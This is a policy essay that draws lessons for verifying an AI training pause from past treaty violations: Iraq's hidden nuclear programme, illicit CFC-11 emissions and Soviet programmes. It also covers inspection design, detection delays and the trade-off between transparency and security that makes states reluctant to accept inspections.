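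### Secret work beside inspected buildings in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors checked that the nuclear material at declared sites matched Iraq's accounts. They regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In the 1980s Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there, and the government built larger plants elsewhere.

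The inspectors were doing the job governments had given them. The standard inspection agreement covered known nuclear facilities and wasn't designed to find secret ones (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Experts say its negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find those, though Baker notes that these experts offer little evidence. The IAEA could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but had never done so to search for a hidden plant.

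The programme was discovered only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about the enrichment work. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying large magnets from a type of machine the United States had used in the 1940s and abandoned. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month.

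Governments took another six years to agree on a remedy. The Additional Protocol, whose standard text the IAEA approved in 1997, requires a state to declare more of its nuclear activities, including research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. It also lets inspectors take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary. Baker found that over half the states without nuclear weapons had accepted it by 2023, but many had not.

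The inspectors' wider rights have not made the search quick. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Baker thinks tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable, since the IAEA has no comprehensive method for finding secret sites. By visiting a site, inspectors then turn one government's tip into evidence that other governments might accept.

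The Iraqi case fits the whaling record closely. Observers who check only what a government shows them can miss a large violation a short walk away, just as an auditor can't sample work that was never logged. The case also shows that an inspection body may hold a legal right for twenty years without using it, so a pause agreement should schedule some challenge inspections every year, including at sites that nobody suspects.

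### A banned gas in the air over Hawaii

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, but it destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. They report their production to a UN secretariat, and by 2006 the reported total was close to zero.

Scientists can check that total without entering a factory. CFC-11 survives in the air for more than 50 years on average and spreads around the globe, so a few remote stations can measure how much the atmosphere contains. Scientists can then work out how much is entering the air from the change in that amount and a rough estimate of how fast sunlight destroys the gas. Some emissions were legal and expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak.

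Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had fallen by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

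Changing winds could have misled Montzka and colleagues, so they looked for other signs. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air carrying industrial pollution from eastern Asia began to contain extra CFC-11 after 2012. Detailed atmospheric models suggested that winds explained at most half of the apparent increase. Faster leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

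Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published *Blowing It* (2018). *Blowing It* reports evidence of CFC-11 use from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces, and calls the practice widespread in the country's foam insulation industry.

Stations closer to the source then narrowed down the location. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from South Korea and Japan. They estimated that eastern China emitted 7 ± 3 gigagrams a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and that this increase explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has identified where the rest came from. Few regions have monitoring stations close enough downwind to reveal a local source.

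Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, back to about their earlier level, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review by the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. China had announced tougher enforcement and carried out inspections, which found only small amounts of illegal production.

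Exposure probably helped to stop the violation, but some producers may have cut back before the public heard about the problem in May 2018. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, a related gas that factories usually produce along with CFC-11, dropped suddenly in about 2016. Emissions of the raw material for both gases fell in about 2017.

### Four cases side by side

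The delay in the table runs from the start of the violation to the first strong evidence of it that reached other governments.

| Case | What governments declared | Independent checks | What first revealed the violation | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling, from 1948 | Detailed but false catches | None on the fleets until foreign observers arrived in 1972 | A Russian scientist, after the Soviet Union had ended | 45 years | None to the secret catches; scientists corrected the data |
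| Soviet biological weapons, from 1975 | Nothing regular until 1987, then laboratories but no weapons work | None | The 1979 outbreak raised suspicion; a defector revealed the programme | 14 years | Private protests, a few visits, then a Russian admission |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, from about 1981 | Some sites and materials | Regular inspections, but only of declared sites | Defeat in war, a defector and searches | About 10 years | Forced dismantling; wider inspection rights from 1997 |
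| CFC-11, from about 2013 | Almost no production | Continuous measurements of the atmosphere | Those measurements | 5 years | Chinese enforcement; emissions fell in 2019 |

The delay before discovery gets shorter as the independent checks get better, but political events also affected the delay, which weakens this as evidence for verification. The Gulf War ended the secrecy around Iraq's programme, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for several more years. The whaling figures came out when they did because the Soviet Union collapsed. Only the five-year delay for CFC-11 shows how long a verification system took to detect a violation.

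The better-supported lesson is that someone needs to hold evidence that the violator can't alter. For CFC-11, that evidence was in the atmosphere. In the two Soviet cases, it was hidden autopsy samples and whale passports. In Iraq, it was the machinery itself, once inspectors could chase it. People with inside knowledge mattered in all four cases, although for CFC-11 the atmospheric measurements came first.

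The CFC-11 case also differs in who cheated. The other violations were state programmes, but nobody has shown that the Chinese government organised the CFC-11 production, and the government could close illegal workshops without confessing to fraud. The case is therefore the best guide to what might happen if a company broke a training pause without its government's approval, though we can learn little from it about a secret government project.

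### Violations that never came to light

The four cases in the table are a biased sample because they include only violations that somebody discovered. Governments that stay in power and keep their archives closed are probably missing from the record more often than governments that fall.

Because of this, the known delays understate how long violations tend to stay secret. Suppose that the average violation stays secret for 20 years, with the same chance of exposure each year, and that a historian studies violations that all began 30 years ago. About 78% of them would have come to light by now, after an average of only 11 years. The historian would underestimate the true average by almost half, because the violations that take longest to expose would be missing from the data.

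Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. First, a government that builds a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, since a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Second, new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a secretly trained model could still be useful.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because historians write about the anthrax outbreak and the slaughter of the humpbacks but rarely about a year in which everyone obeyed a treaty. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT. There are about 185 such members, so fewer than 4% are known to have tried. None acquired the bomb while still a member, although North Korea did after leaving.

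Other nuclear agreements have worked well too. Neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have kept far more long-range weapons than their treaties allowed. In the three treaties with extensive inspections, Baker found only one allegation of serious secret cheating, an American accusation that Russia had tested a banned medium-range missile. The Montreal Protocol has also had successes, and the extra 13 gigagrams of CFC-11 were small compared with them, at less than 4% of the 350 that the world emitted each year in the late 1980s.

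A low rate of known cheating doesn't show that verification prevented cheating. Most members of the NPT had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. Baker describes a 2002 treaty on nuclear forces that American intelligence agencies said they couldn't confidently verify, though they expected Russia to comply because keeping the weapons was expensive. Counting such agreements as successes would make verification look more effective than it is, especially for a training pause, which would forbid something its members badly wanted to do.

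Baker also reports that the strongest nuclear inspection system of each type has had no known major failure and has detected every known serious attempt to cheat. But there have been only a few such attempts, and a system that caught three out of three could still have only a 37% chance of catching each one (the one-sided lower 95% confidence limit). The record is also partly circular, because attempts that nobody detected aren't counted.

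Comparing the same inspectors before and after their rights changed is more informative. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under the older agreements, and inspections failed to reveal them. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while the Additional Protocol applied to it. However, the protocol has a shorter record. A government that plans to cheat can also decline to join it, so a pause agreement should make its strongest inspections mandatory.

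### What inspectors might give away

Better inspections may work, but governments seldom agree to them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government win a war or an arms race.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

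[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that monitoring reveals an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *S* is the total benefit the two states get from having a deal. *G* is what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

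Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring has to reveal at least 33% of efforts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the requirement rises to 88%. Monitoring therefore has to be much more intrusive for a faster technology. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns immediately when an effort succeeds. That might not be true of AI, so the requirement would probably be higher still.

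There is also an upper limit on *τ*. As *τ* rises, the monitoring state learns more about the other's weaknesses, and at some point it would do better to exploit them than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum *τ* needed to detect cheating is below this limit.

Iraq after 1991 shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

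That is a warning about a proposed AI rule that would let other countries presume a violation if a government refused an inspection. A government might refuse only because the building also contains military secrets. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that can't let inspectors into a particular place must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way, such as by giving access to an adjacent location. An AI agreement could require the same, and let other countries presume a violation only if the government offered no reasonable alternative.

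Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in a dockyard that spies could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so checking them would have required inspections. Britain resisted these because they would have revealed how poorly armed it was. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to limit the military ones without losing the civilian ones.

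A large data centre, like the battleship, is hard to hide because satellites can find it. But the work inside is hard to classify, as with the aircraft, because the same chips can serve customers or train a weapon.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on how to verify a ban on medium-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty had narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. Researchers want to attach devices to AI chips for the same purpose.

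Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could also ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. The IAEA is an encouraging example, since it says nobody has substantiated a leak of its confidential inspection data since 1970. But a leaked copy of an advanced model would be far more useful to a rival than a nuclear plant's accounts, and neither the United States nor China would readily trust a neutral body to protect its models.

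### How AI differs from all four

Computation releases no traceable gas like CFC-11. Uranium is also easier to trace than computation, because its particles cling to buildings. In Iran, inspectors using the wider rights sampled three suspect sites and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. An inspector who reached a data centre a month after a secret training run would find no such residue if the operator had erased the files. The only lasting trace would be one the parties had arranged in advance, such as a record from a monitoring device.

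*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. This is a strong argument against treaties that limit what a model may do, but a weaker one against a limit on compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

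Inspectors would also have much less time to detect secret AI training. The IAEA sets the interval between inspections, usually one, three or twelve months, according to how quickly a state could turn a given material into a weapon. By the same reasoning, the draft treaty's limit on training would require intervals measured in hours. The five-year delay in detecting the extra CFC-11 emissions did little lasting harm. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions up to 2019 will delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years. But a five-year delay in detecting secret AI training could outlast the pause.

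Verifiers of an AI training pause would have one clear advantage that the other bans lacked, because advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers that inspectors could monitor. By contrast, anthrax grows in nature, many countries have uranium, and small factories can make CFC-11 from a common industrial chemical.

Iraq's experience suggests that this advantage also has a limit. Its magnets were for an enrichment method so old that few people expected anyone to revive it, and export controls on modern enrichment equipment did little to prevent its use. A government that couldn't buy the newest AI chips might similarly combine older ones, or chips that the rules don't list. A registry should therefore cover any chip that could contribute much to training, and the parties should review the list of covered chips often.

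The military value of AI may matter more than any of these differences. China gave up very little when it shut down makers of foam gas. A government might believe that abandoning a secret AI project meant giving up a decisive weapon, so it would try harder to hide the project and be less willing to admit inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *G* would be very large. They note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters less when the other side has a hundred. Major powers might likewise tolerate more uncertainty under a pause that left them all with strong models and good cyber defences than under one that left them vulnerable to a small secret advance.

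Baker is fairly optimistic despite these difficulties. He considers only rules on training that uses large numbers of specialised chips, and argues that suitable preparation could reduce the foreseeable obstacles to ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. Governments would need secure ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and a modest inspection system they could expand quickly. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than for nuclear safeguards, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022.

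As Baker says, all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. But the IAEA gained its wider rights only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and an AI agreement may not get a second chance after a failure of that size. It would be safer to write the stronger powers into the first version and have them take effect automatically after an agreed event, such as a shipment of chips going missing.
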